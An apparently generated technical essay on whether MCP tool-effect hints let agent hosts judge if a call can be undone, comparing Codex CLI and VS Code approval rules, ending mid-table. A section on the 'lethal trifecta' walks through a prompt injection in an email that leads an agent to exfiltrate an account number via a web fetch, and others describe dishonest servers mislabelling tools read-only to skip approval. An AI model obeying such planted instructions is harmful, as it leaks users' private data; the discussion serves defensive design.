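# Declared tool-effect annotations as evidence of whether an AI agent's action can be undone

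## What MCP tool annotations say, and what it means to undo an action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions, such as searching mail or deleting a file, that other software carries out for the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to find and call tools supplied by separate programs. Since March 2025, MCP has let a tool's supplier attach up to four yes-or-no statements about the tool's effects, for instance that it only reads data or that it may destroy some. These statements are called annotations, and each of the four is called a "hint".

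An application that runs an agent unattended could use hints to let harmless calls through and pause for a person before any call that can't be undone. But the four hints describe several properties of a tool, and none of them is exactly whether a call can be undone.

### How a tool call works

The server is the program that supplies tools and describes them, and its author writes the hints. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. In the Model Context Protocol architecture the host opens a separate connection, called a client, to each server. It also enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions. (Much of the documentation uses "client" for the host as well.)

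A call begins when the host requests the server's list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, a description, a schema of the arguments it takes and any hints the author supplied. The host offers these tools to the model, which picks one and writes out the arguments, such as a recipient and a message body. The host then either forwards the call or holds it for the user's approval. The call can't change anything until the server receives it. The server returns the result to the model through the host. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

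The host receives the hints with the tool list, before the model has written any arguments. They describe a tool in general, so the host reads the same four values whether a call trashes one old receipt or a whole project folder.

A server can still flag a particular call when it is made, through a mechanism called elicitation. Instead of finishing the call, the server returns a question. The host puts the question to the user, who can accept, decline or dismiss it, and then retries the call with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol (2026), announcing the revision of 28 July 2026, quotes Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, as saying that his team wants tools that confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or check with the user before running a query that would delete data. Unlike a hint, elicitation can depend on the call's arguments and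 the current state, but it still relies on the server's author to have written the question.

### The four hints and the trust rule

The hints entered the protocol in revision 2025-03-26. Each is optional, and each has a default that applies when the author leaves it out.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Meaning if false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify it | false |
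| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive updates | The tool makes only additive updates | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | Repeating it may have a further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | The tool works in a closed domain, as a memory store does | true |

The annotations destructiveHint and idempotentHint have meaning only when readOnlyHint is false, because a tool that changes nothing has no updates to classify and is harmless to repeat. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the C# library, defines a read-only tool as one that does not create, update or delete data in any system and whose only side effect is the computing it uses.

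For each of the four hints, the reassuring value (non-destructive, read-only, idempotent or closed-world) is the stronger claim. A tool author who sets destructiveHint to false promises that no call will destroy anything, whereas one who sets it to true says only that some call might. The defaults are the weaker values, so a host that follows them will treat a tool with no hints as one that can modify its environment, destroy things, do further damage when repeated, and reach the outside world. The Model Context Protocol maintainers call these defaults deliberately cautious, and concede that hosts vary in how strictly they honour them.

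The current Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to "consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". According to comments in the schema, the file that formally defines the protocol's messages, these hints are not guaranteed to describe a tool faithfully, and a host should never base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted server. The maintainers settled on this compromise after reviewers of the original proposal asked what a host could do with a flag it could not trust.

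Neither wording defines a trusted server, and the protocol gives a host no way to find out which servers deserve trust. A server sends its name and version with its results, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* warns that these are self-reported, that the protocol does not verify them, and that nobody should rely on them for security decisions. A host needs another basis for trust, such as a company running its own servers behind its own login. According to the maintainers, most hosts treat installing a server as the sign of trust and draw no finer distinction.

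Tool annotations did not change in the current revision, 2026-07-28. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists many changes, including the removal of sessions, but none to tool annotations. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a set of Python models that a script generates from the new schema, has the same four annotation definitions and defaults as the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). None of the several proposals for new annotations has entered the schema.

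### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

A call is *reversible* if someone already entitled to restore the earlier state can do so fully. It is *compensable* if nobody can restore that state exactly, but a further action can compensate for the call's effect at a bounded, known cost, such as a refund minus a fee. It is *irreversible* if neither restoration nor compensation is possible.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for full restoration, and an undo button alone does not guarantee them. There must be a complete record of the prior state. The party that wants to restore that state must already be able to do so without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An audit log can meet the first requirement but fail the second, because it shows what a record used to contain without giving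 anyone the means to restore it.

Software people tend to forget the last requirement. Once a recipient has read a message, deleting every stored copy does not undo the reading. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, puts such effects in a separate tier called "agent-reversible". The runtime can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen what the agent did. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of an agent that withdraws an offer to a supplier. If the supplier has already acted on the offer, the withdrawal succeeds but does not undo what the supplier did.

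Their other running example shows an action that cannot be compensated. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time to save a few seconds. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget, so the agent cancels them. This removes the hotel booking, but the flight is non-refundable, so the €900 is lost. A call to the same tool would have been compensable if the agent had chosen a fare that allowed cancellation for a fixed fee.

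Compensation can also leave a residue too small for most people to care about. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a table with automatic numbering in SQLite, a common database, and then dropped the table. Dropping it left behind an empty internal bookkeeping table. Because the earlier state was not restored exactly, they class table creation as compensable.

Some cases don't fit the three terms well. Waghmare and Sufi use a five-level scale that adds "no effect" at the bottom and, just below "irreversible", a level for effects that are hard to recover from because recovery takes a human, an outside process or an open-ended effort. Deleting a file that only a support desk can restore is one example. For a host deciding whether to allow a call, such a case is closest to irreversible, because the effort needed for recovery and its chance of success are still unknown.

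The definition also has to account for time. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy to undo the agent's edit. This brought back the exact starting state but erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the other. When the two edits fell on the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged. So a call can be reversible when the agent makes it but harder to reverse an hour later, even if the agent does nothing more.

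### A hint as a prior

Since a hint describes a tool in general, the most it can give a host is a prior, meaning a probability that a call is irreversible, estimated before anyone looks at the arguments, the current state or the tool's code. Write I for "this call is irreversible" and h for the hints the host has read. Bayes' rule gives

P(I | h) / P(not I | h) = [P(I) / P(not I)] × [P(h | I) / P(h | not I)]

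The first factor on the right is the odds that a tool in general is irreversible. The second is how much more often authors attach those hints to irreversible tools than to other ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five tools that write data is irreversible, and that authors set destructiveHint to true on 80% of the irreversible ones and 40% of the rest. Seeing "true" then doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of one third, while seeing "false" cuts them to 1:12, or about 8%. Both shifts are useful, but a host that relied on the hint alone would be wrong fairly often in both directions.

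Treating a missing destructiveHint as true is a sensible rule when a host doesn't know what a tool does, but it adds little evidence about the tool, because the author never made that claim. A host that wants an accurate estimate has to distinguish a hint the author set to true from one the author left unset, even if it handles both the same way. The trust rule applies to the formula's second factor, which describes authors in general and can be badly wrong about an author who means to deceive.

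### Five tools

An example server gives an agent access to someone's mail and files through five tools. Its search_mail tool finds messages, create_draft saves an unsent message, send_mail sends a message, move_to_trash puts a file in the trash, and empty_trash permanently deletes everything there. Google runs a similar MCP server for Gmail that lets agents search mail, create drafts and label messages. The two trash tools in the example behave like the trash in Google Drive.

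A careful and honest author might annotate them like this.

| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint | Can anyone undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_mail | true | no meaning | no meaning | true | Nothing to undo |
| create_draft | false | false | false | false | Reversible: delete the draft |
| send_mail | false | false | false | true | Irreversible once the message is out |
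| move_to_trash | false | true | true | false | Reversible for 30 days |
| empty_trash | false | true | true | false | Irreversible, bar a request to the provider |

A few of these values are debatable. The developer of search_mail could call a mailbox a closed domain, but strangers write much of its content, and the maintainers advise treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content. The last column is less debatable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades agents' actions by how hard they are to undo, likewise rates drafts as fully reversible and external communication as hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi go further and class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message.

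Sending an email is additive because it doesn't remove or overwrite anything. A developer who follows the schema will therefore set destructiveHint to false, as they would for a tool that saves a draft. A host that asks for confirmation only when a tool is marked destructive would send the email without asking. Only openWorldHint distinguishes the two tools, and it is a poor proxy for irreversibility because booking a hotel room with free cancellation is also an open-world action.

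Trash tools present the opposite problem, because moving a file to the trash is hardly an additive update, yet it can be undone. Google keeps a trashed Drive file for 30 days and lets people restore it. A program can also restore it through Google's API by marking the file as no longer trashed. After 30 days Google deletes the file without any further call, and none of the four hints can specify that deadline. Emptying the trash deletes the files at once, although Google has told owners that it may be able to recover them within 25 days if they ask. The agent cannot recover them itself, and recovery is not guaranteed. Google warns on its *Method* page for permanently deleting a Gmail message that the operation "cannot be undone" and points developers to the trash instead.

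The two trash tools in the table have identical hints, so any rule that uses only the four hints must give both the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. Waghmare and Sufi's software contains such a rule, for use when a trusted server has supplied hints and nothing better is available. It does well on the first three tools, rating the search as having no effect, the draft as restorable and the sent message as irreversible. It rates both trash tools as "hard to recover", which is defensible for emptying the trash but wrong for moving a file into it. The rule also cannot rate any tool as "compensable", because no hint covers refunds, fees or cancellation.

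An author could break the tie by setting destructiveHint to false on move_to_trash because the file survives. The author would then be interpreting "destructive" as "unrecoverable", as perhaps many people would. But the schema contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, and a host cannot tell which meaning the author intended.

The idempotent hint invites a different mistake, because "safe to repeat" sounds like "safe". Write f for what a call does to the state of the world, s. The call is idempotent if f(f(s)) = f(s), and reversible if some available action g takes f(s) back to s. Permanent deletion meets the first condition easily, as deleting a deleted file does nothing, and fails the second. (Even the first holds only while nothing else moves. If someone trashes another file between two calls to empty_trash, the second call destroys that file as well.)

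Idempotence makes undoing slightly harder. If an idempotent call f changes a state s, then calling it on s or on f(s) gives the same result, so the host cannot tell from the result which state came before. For example, restoring a file from the trash correctly undoes move_to_trash only if the file was in its folder before the call, not if it was already in the trash. To distinguish these cases, the host needs a record of the earlier state, which is the first of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements. Trofimov and Novikov argue more broadly that properties such as idempotence and invertibility do not fall on a single scale from reversible to irreversible, so knowing one does not determine the others.

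## The case for acting on declared hints

A host only has to choose between running a call and stopping to ask, so a rough signal of whether the call can be undone may be good enough. The Model Context Protocol maintainers made this case in March 2026. They accepted that hints can be wrong and described four things a host can still do with them.

The most common use of declared hints is to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up old files and the agent picks a deletion tool. Because the tool is marked destructive, the host lists the files and waits for the user to confirm. If a tool is marked read-only and comes from a trusted server, the host can run it without asking.

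Hints can also support graduated trust, in which a host gives more weight to hints from servers it knows better. A company can base policy on hints from its internal servers, while the maintainers call hints from a server found on the internet "informational at best".

Hints can also tell people what a tool does before they run it. The maintainers found no host in production that let users filter tools by hint or showed hints in its approval prompts. The closest feature was GitHub's read-only mode, which limits an agent to tools that only read. About 17% of users had turned it on, a respectable share for an optional restriction. This is evidence that people want to separate reading from writing, but it is little help in judging how well hints distinguish one kind of write from another.

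Finally, hints can feed a policy engine, which is software that checks each call against an organisation's rules. For example, a rule might block open-world tools once a session has read private data.

The maintainers also proposed testing any new hint by asking what a host would do differently on seeing it, an idea from a comment by one of them, Jonathan Hefner. The four existing hints pass because a host can skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning for a destructive one, retry a failed call if the tool is idempotent, and check an open-world tool's output for planted instructions. None of these behaviours involves undoing anything. If hints are for choosing when to ask the user for approval, it matters less that they describe reversibility badly.

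### Why a missing hint is cheap

Asking has a cost, c, in time and attention. It prevents a loss, L, only if the call is irreversible (probability p), the user doesn't want it (probability m), and the person who is asked notices (probability q). Treating these as independent, a host should ask when

p × m × q × L > c

Suppose that one call in 50 is unwanted, that people notice half of those when prompted, and that an unwanted irreversible call is 1,000 times as bad as a prompt. The host should then ask whenever p is above 10%. With the earlier illustrative figures, it should ask about a tool marked destructive (p is a third) or one with no hint (a fifth), and let a tool marked non-destructive (about 8%) run without asking. The hint therefore improves the decision even though it is wrong fairly often.

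The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss is 10,000 times as bad as having to answer a prompt, the threshold falls to 1%, and the estimate stays above it whichever value the hint has. A host connected to a company's main database should probably prompt the user before every write.

The cautious defaults fit this reasoning well. A tool author who forgets a hint, or sets it too cautiously, causes an unnecessary prompt. Only a false claim of safety can cause an unapproved deletion. People who see too many unnecessary prompts may stop reading them, which would lower q, but forgetting a hint still leads to the less harmful of the two errors.

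A missing hint also tends to get noticed. GitHub's coding agent runs a tool without asking only if readOnlyHint is explicitly true, and developers found it prompting users over tools that only fetched data. They suspected that one cause was that tools called by an old name had lost their hints. They proposed finding the tools in GitHub's own server that lacked the hint and adding an automatic check that rejects any new tool without an explicit value. They rejected the easy fix of treating a missing hint as read-only because it would grant too much permission. In *Quick Fix*, Taylor describes how ChatGPT's developer mode displayed all the tools on his server as write tools, although they only fetched articles, until he added the missing hints.

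When a tool is wrongly marked read-only, no confirmation prompt appears, so users get no sign of the mistake. Their complaints will therefore correct overly cautious annotations, which cause unnecessary prompts, much faster than falsely reassuring ones.

Vaughan (2026), in *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*, describes a cycle in which tool authors omit hints because most hosts ignore them, and hosts ignore hints because most authors omit them. OpenAI's terminal coding agent, Codex CLI, can help break this cycle because it runs read-only tools in parallel, so an accurate hint makes the agent faster. This is a good reason for hosts to act on hints, but it also mildly tempts authors to mislabel their tools, since any tool marked read-only gets the speed-up, whether or not the marking is true.

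### The rule in Codex CLI

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what happens to a tool call in the source code of 41 open-source hosts and developer toolkits. Codex CLI was the only one they classed as deciding from annotations. Its default rule works like this:

1. If destructiveHint is true, ask.
2. Otherwise, if readOnlyHint is true, run the call.
3. Otherwise, if destructiveHint and openWorldHint are both explicitly false, run the call.
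4. In every other case, including a tool with no hints at all, ask.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool declared destructive always needs approval in Codex, even if it is also declared read-only. The read-only hint used to take precedence, until colby-oai (2026) changed the code in February 2026 in *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*. The change seems right, because a tool's author has little to gain from falsely declaring it destructive.

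The same piece of code shows that the protocol's cautious defaults have no effect until a host implements them. Even after the February change, Codex asked for approval only if a tool was explicitly marked as destructive, or as both not read-only and open-world. A tool with no hints met neither condition, so an unannotated version of empty_trash would have run without a prompt. As late as July, *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) still listed unannotated tools as running freely in Codex's "auto" mode. In the newer reading by Yao and colleagues, these tools do trigger a prompt, which is what the argument from cautious defaults requires.

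The Codex rule does well on the five mail and file tools when they have the hints a careful author would give them. The table compares it with two simpler rules.

| Tool | Ask only if marked destructive | Codex CLI default | Ask unless marked read-only | Is the effect irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_mail | Run | Run | Run | No effect |
| create_draft | Run | Run | Ask | No |
| send_mail | Run | Ask | Ask | Yes |
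| move_to_trash | Ask | Ask | Ask | No, for 30 days |
| empty_trash | Ask | Ask | Ask | Yes, in practice |

Codex asks before sending the email because send_mail is marked open-world, so it fails the condition that allows a new draft to be created without a prompt. Its one mistake is an unnecessary prompt before moving a file to the trash. No rule based on the hints alone could avoid that prompt without also allowing empty_trash to run without one.

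This success depends on a single value, though. If send_mail's developer marks it closed-world, Codex will send the message without asking for approval. The developer could do this in good faith. The maintainers say that openWorldHint depends more than any other hint on where a tool runs, because "external" might mean outside the company network or only outside the local machine. Someone writing a mail tool for internal use could reasonably call the company's mail system closed, even though sending a message can't be undone once a colleague has read it.

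Editing tools carry a similar risk. Suppose a tool replaces the text of a document and keeps no earlier version. Under the schema, this is destructive, but an author who thinks "destructive" means deleting the whole document might set the hint to false. If the tool is also closed-world, Codex will let it overwrite the text without asking.

### Skipping only the reads

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, follows the last rule in the table, which is simpler. Yao and colleagues found that it prompts before ordinary MCP calls, except for tools marked read-only and servers running inside a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. On the five tools, this produces two unnecessary prompts, for the draft and the trash, compared with one in Codex. But a wrong openWorldHint can't cause a missed prompt, and neither, as Yao and colleagues point out, can a wrong destructiveHint. VS Code depends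 only on tools marked read-only being read-only, which is the easiest of the four claims to get right.

VS Code is moving away from this rule. According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, the rule applies only in the older "Local" harness (the software that runs an agent's session), which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. In the newer Copilot harness, approval depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and any approvals the user has already given. Microsoft tells server authors not to assume that readOnlyHint bypasses approval, because annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants". Users of the Copilot harness can also choose "Allow all", but VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that this skips confirmation even for potentially destructive calls to external tools.

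OpenAI, by contrast, has added the simple rule as an option. Since July 2026, Codex users have been able to select a "writes" mode, in which only tools marked read-only, and not also marked destructive, run without a prompt. The mode also removes the choice to approve a tool once and skip later prompts. Vaughan describes this as a way to keep one "yes" from covering everything that follows. It makes up for some of what a hint leaves out, because a hint, like a remembered approval, covers every call to a tool, whereas prompting each time shows a person the actual arguments.

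### Combining hints with other signals

The maintainers argue that hints needn't be perfectly trustworthy if a policy engine checks them against other evidence. In the Bayes formula from the previous section, each further signal multiplies the odds again, provided it is independent of the hint once we know whether the call is irreversible. A tool's name and description add less than they seem to, because the same author wrote the hints and would probably repeat any mistake about the tool in all three. The call's arguments are better evidence, and so are any limits the host places on what the server can reach.

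Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes a Codex setting that disables every tool marked as destructive in a given app, and another that does the same for open-world tools. Because these settings block the tools outright, the user never sees a prompt that they might approve by reflex. An administrator could use them to let an agent read a customer database while blocking any record-deletion tool that is marked as destructive.

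Codex can also send a call to a second AI agent for review instead of to a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this covers MCP calls that need approval because of their annotations. The reviewer looks for destructive actions and data leaks, among other things. It can allow low- and medium-risk calls, needs sufficient evidence of the user's authorisation to allow calls between medium and critical risk, and must refuse critical ones. If the review cannot be completed, the call does not run. For a call to move_to_trash, this could remove the unnecessary prompt while still having the call reviewed.

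But the reviewer evaluates only calls that already need approval. Calls to a tool falsely marked read-only bypass both the person and the reviewer, so the extra evidence can't be used to correct the hint. The extra check therefore helps mostly when hints are too cautious. To catch falsely reassuring hints as well, a host would have to test the calls that skip approval because of them, perhaps by sampling at random if checking every call is impractical.

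### When installation is the only sign of trust

This case assumes that the host knows which servers to trust. The objection is that most hosts don't. If a host trusts every server that has been installed, the protocol's warning about untrusted hints never applies. The maintainers concede that this is a problem in current practice, and call graduated trust "more of a design opportunity than a widely shipped feature".

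The concession is serious, but it weakens only some uses of hints. A host needs to trust a server before it skips a prompt because of that server's hint, but not before it adds one, since a false warning leads at most to an unnecessary question. In February 2026, OpenAI's developers extended Codex's prompts from OpenAI's own app connections to any server a user adds, as recorded in *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers*. This is harmless when a hint from an unfamiliar server triggers a prompt, but when the hint suppresses one, the host is relying on the kind of claim that the maintainers say isn't actionable without trust, because a dishonest server can make it as easily as an honest one.

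A host could therefore accept cautious values from any server and reassuring values only from servers that somebody has vouched for. Codex users can already approximate this by hand by setting each app's approval mode. Vaughan's sample configuration leaves GitHub's tools in the "auto" mode and puts a database in "writes". For an unfamiliar server, users could choose the mode that prompts before every call. Whoever writes the configuration has to decide which servers to trust, since the protocol leaves this out, and will have to revise that decision whenever a server changes hands or adds a tool.

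## The case against relying on hints that cannot be verified

The objection about trust dates from the review of the original proposal, which *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) credits to Basil Hosmer of Anthropic. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed it and agreed that the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but he wondered how a host "makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". According to Model Context Protocol's account of the exchange, Hosmer then went further and wanted hosts to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, especially those that describe how a tool operates.

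Hosmer's rule even covered the title, a display name that an author can attach to a tool. This seems safer than the maintainers' current view that the title is harmless because the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen. People approving a call may go by the tool's title, and a deletion tool called "Tidy my notes" would probably get approvals it shouldn't. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations*, a page for the Kotlin library, also warns that a title may misdescribe its tool.

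### Only reassurance changes what the host does

A host can safely accept a warning from any server, but if it already follows the cautious defaults, the warning rarely changes anything. If an unfamiliar server marks its delete_file tool as destructive, the host asks for approval, as it would have with no hint. Only a read-only mark could change that, but the host has no reason to believe one, because a dishonest author would make the same claim. This host would therefore show the same prompts whether it accepted only warnings from unfamiliar servers or ignored all their hints.

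Warnings from unknown tool providers do help a host that ignores the defaults, or one that responds with more than a prompt, as Codex does when an administrator has disabled all destructive tools. But they help only when the provider is honest, since a dishonest one would leave the warning out.

The more often authors give irreversible tools the same hints as harmless ones, the closer the second factor in the Bayes formula gets to 1, where the hint no longer shifts the odds. Nothing in the protocol exposes such authors. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy points out that no signature or outside check exists between what an author types and what a host reads. More detailed declarations would have the same weakness, because an author who lies in one field can lie in the others.

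### The web's experience with GET

Honest authors can cause the same harm, as web developers found out in 2005. In HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages, every request has a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form. IETF's *RFC 9110*, the current standard, defines GET as "safe", meaning that the sender neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. This definition is meant to let search crawlers and prefetching software follow links without causing harm. GET therefore serves much the same purpose for a crawler as readOnlyHint does for a host.

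Nothing in HTTP forces a site to make GET requests safe. In April 2002, on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Prescod called a safe operation a contract that the user will never be penalised for using it. Masinter said that whether GET was safe depended on the server. Fielding (2002), who co-wrote the HTTP specification, explained that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET request to be safe, but not its results. If a request causes someone to lose money or data, he wrote, the site's implementation is at fault.

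Google launched a test version of its Web Accelerator on 4 May 2005, which sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked. Two days later Jason Fried (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, reported that customers of his software company, 37signals, had lost pages from Backpack, its new online organiser. The accelerator had been following the "delete" links. It bypassed any "Are you sure?" box because the box appears only when a person clicks.

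Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, adds that a few users complained of deleted accounts, and that 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. Fried conceded that deletions should technically use buttons, which can send a POST request, instead of links. Google also used a second signal besides GET. Marissa Mayer, its director of consumer web products, said the accelerator skipped links containing a question mark, on the assumption that a deletion link would have one. She allowed that the assumption might be wrong. The second signal would not help with a deletion link that used GET and had no question mark.

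Many developers thought they had done nothing wrong. The HTTP specification of the time said that GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, but Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that another standard defines "SHOULD NOT" in a way that allows exceptions. David Heinemeier Hansson, of 37signals, argued in the comments under Fried's post that a login had always kept crawlers away from links that did more than retrieve. But the accelerator ran alongside the user's browser and could reach whatever the logged-in user could. Likewise, a login doesn't protect a mail account from an AI agent that already has access to it.

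Some reads also change things. Bicking (2005), in *Google at it again*, gave the example of opening an email, which should be a GET request but also marks the message as read. A developer writing a mail-reading tool has the same difficulty choosing a value for readOnlyHint.

The web's standards writers kept the declaration and added to the duties that come with it. *RFC 7231* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) requires the owner of a link such as "page?do=delete" to disable the deletion when a GET request arrives. The passage that developers were quoting in 2005 did not include this duty. *Action View Navigation Helpers*, part of the manual for the popular web framework Ruby on Rails, still describes a button as the safest way to stop "search bots or accelerators" from changing data. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (IETF, 2025) adds a method, explicitly safe and idempotent, for searches too complex to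 fit in a web address. Security specialists remain wary, though. *CWE-650*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, covers any protection that assumes a GET request changes nothing.

The history of GET gives some support to relying on hints, since crawlers still depend on the unverified declaration that GET requests are read-only. But a site owner who misuses GET loses their own data or customers, as 37signals did, and so has a strong reason to fix the problem. An author who falsely marks an MCP tool read-only harms the user and may lose nothing.

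MCP does have a better default, because a tool with no hints counts as one that may write. A plain link sends a GET request whether or not its author meant to promise anything, so Google was relying on promises that many developers had never knowingly made. Mozilla's browser had used a similar opt-in design, prefetching almost only where a site had asked for it, and Bicking thought this worked fine.

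### Hints and contracts

The Model Context Protocol maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they say, its proposer is really asking for a contract, and should look to the authorisation system or the software that runs the tool. (Prescod's "contract" was weaker, a promise that settles who is to blame. MCP's hints are weaker still, because the schema disclaims their accuracy.)

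readOnlyHint lets a host skip the confirmation prompt, which is safe only if the hint is true. The maintainers say hints work best when they stay useful even if some servers get them wrong. That is reasonable when a mistake can be undone. A host that wrongly skips the prompt for create_draft leaves the user with a stray draft to delete, but after the same mistake with empty_trash, the user cannot recover the files.

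The alternative is to enforce limits that don't depend on the declaration. If a tool declared read-only tries to write outside its sandbox, the operating system blocks the write. A network rule can block all traffic except to listed addresses. If the server holds a credential that only permits reading, the mail provider will reject an attempt to send, regardless of the hints.

Google Cloud combines tool labels with enforced access policies. Its *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes policies that let an administrator restrict a project or a whole organisation to read-only tools. The sample rule in Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* treats a tool with no read-only label as one that writes. A forbidden call fails with an error, so neither the model nor the user can override the block. The policies cover only Google's own MCP servers, where Google writes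 the label, runs the tool and enforces the rule. But the rule enforces the label without checking what the tool does. If Google mistakenly labelled a tool that writes as read-only, the policy would allow the call, whereas a credential without write permission would still stop the write.

A curated registry could also check the hints against a server's source code, as Stacklok's *tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, a vendor's post, suggests. For instance, it could confirm that a tool marked read-only writes no external state. This would answer Spahr-Summers's objection for the servers the registry covered. But reviewers would have to repeat the check for every new version, and when a server runs on its author's own computers, a host can't easily confirm that the server is running the reviewed code.

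Dumbris, who promotes a proxy that sits between agents and servers, proposes inferring hints from what tools do when they run. A proxy could infer good hints for a tool that agents call often. But if a tool's effects are irreversible, the first call the proxy observes may be the one that does the damage.

These checks matter more as hints spread, because requiring an author to fill in a hint doesn't make it true. Nuri (2025), in a post he has since updated, reports that by October 2026 most of the hosts he checked acted on hints, and that Anthropic's connector directory and OpenAI's plugin review both required them.

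### When every hint is true

A session can go badly wrong even when every tool author has been honest and careful, because the risk of a tool depends on what else the agent can do. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in an email or web page. The maintainers give the example of a mail search, whose safety can't be judged without knowing the agent's other tools.

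Suppose the agent from the earlier example also has a tool that fetches web pages. A stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions, and search_mail returns it. The model follows the instructions, searches for a bank statement, and fetches a page on the attacker's site whose address contains the account number. The attacker can then read the number in the site's access log. HTTP's definition of a safe request explicitly allows such logging. Both tools are read-only in the ordinary sense, so the Codex default and VS Code's older rule would each run all three calls without asking. The disclosure of private data to an outsider can't be undone, even though no single call seemed to leave anything to undo.

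No author could have put this in a hint, because users combine tools from several servers and a server's author can't know what the others will be. The host has the full list of tools, and it could track what happens in a session and tighten its rules once the agent has read private data or untrusted text. To do this, it would need better labels than MCP's four hints. Vaughan maps the hints onto two parts of the trifecta, but Dumbris objects that none of the hints marks sensitive data, and that openWorldHint covers both reading untrusted content and sending data out.

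Among the five mail and file tools, search_mail is marked open-world, so a rule that blocks open-world tools after the agent has read private data would stop the web fetch but also a second, harmless mail search. A separate label for untrusted output would help. Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface* documents one for tools that web pages offer through the browser, alongside a read-only hint.

The maintainers point to network controls and sandboxing for an actual guarantee against leaks. A list of permitted addresses would have stopped the fetch from the attacker's site even if every hint had been missing.

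### What a sandbox leaves undecided

The same list would not have stopped the agent from emailing the statement. The mail server has to reach the mail provider, and a request to send a message goes to the same network address as a request to save a draft, so a rule about addresses can't separate them. A sandbox can't undo the email either. Discarding the sandbox restores the local files, but the provider has already delivered the message.

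Credentials allow finer control, but only as fine as the provider's permissions. If a provider offers one permission for reading mail and another for sending it, an administrator can grant the first and withhold the second. If it offers a single permission for all changes to files, an agent that is allowed to move a file to the trash is also allowed to empty the trash. The administrator then has to choose between blocking a useful, reversible action and permitting an irreversible one. Restricting a tool's access limits the damage it can do, but somebody still has to judge which of the remaining calls can be undone.

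Setting the limits also requires that judgement. An administrator who lets an agent draft messages but not send them has decided which effect matters, perhaps after reading the tool descriptions and hints. This is better than leaving the decision to an unknown author, because the administrator bears the consequences. However, the administrator still decides before anyone has seen the particular call.

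According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. This makes sense for a coding agent whose work stays in a backed-up local folder, where almost any mistake can be reversed, but much less sense for an agent that can cancel bookings or write to customers, because it has permission to do things that can't be undone.

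## The case for declaring more about undoing and compensation

The four hints leave out most of the facts needed to judge whether a call can be undone. Before an agent books a hotel room, for example, its host would need to check whether another tool can cancel the booking, what cancelling costs, and the deadline for cancelling. The hotel's booking system holds these facts, and a server's developer could pass them on, but MCP has no annotation for them. Some researchers conclude that the hints fail mainly because they contain too little, and that tools should declare more.

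### Eight anomalies

Trofimov and Novikov list eight kinds of failure between an agent and its tools, which they call anomalies. For each one, they work out what would prevent it and check whether MCP's hints can express that.

The first three anomalies arise when an agent can't tell whether a call worked. For example, if an agent pays an invoice but the confirmation gets lost, the agent can't distinguish this from a failed payment. If it pays again, it pays twice. But if the payment did fail, carrying on means treating an unpaid invoice as paid, and requesting a refund may return money the agent never spent. The remaining anomalies arise from the structure of a task, or from what other agents and people do in the meantime.

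| Anomaly | Example | What would prevent it | Can the hints express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice | A way to recognise a repeated request | Partly, through idempotentHint |
| Missing effect | An order goes ahead although its payment failed | A reliable report of the outcome, and all-or-nothing completion of linked calls | No |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent obtains a refund for a payment that never happened | A check of the outcome before compensating | No |
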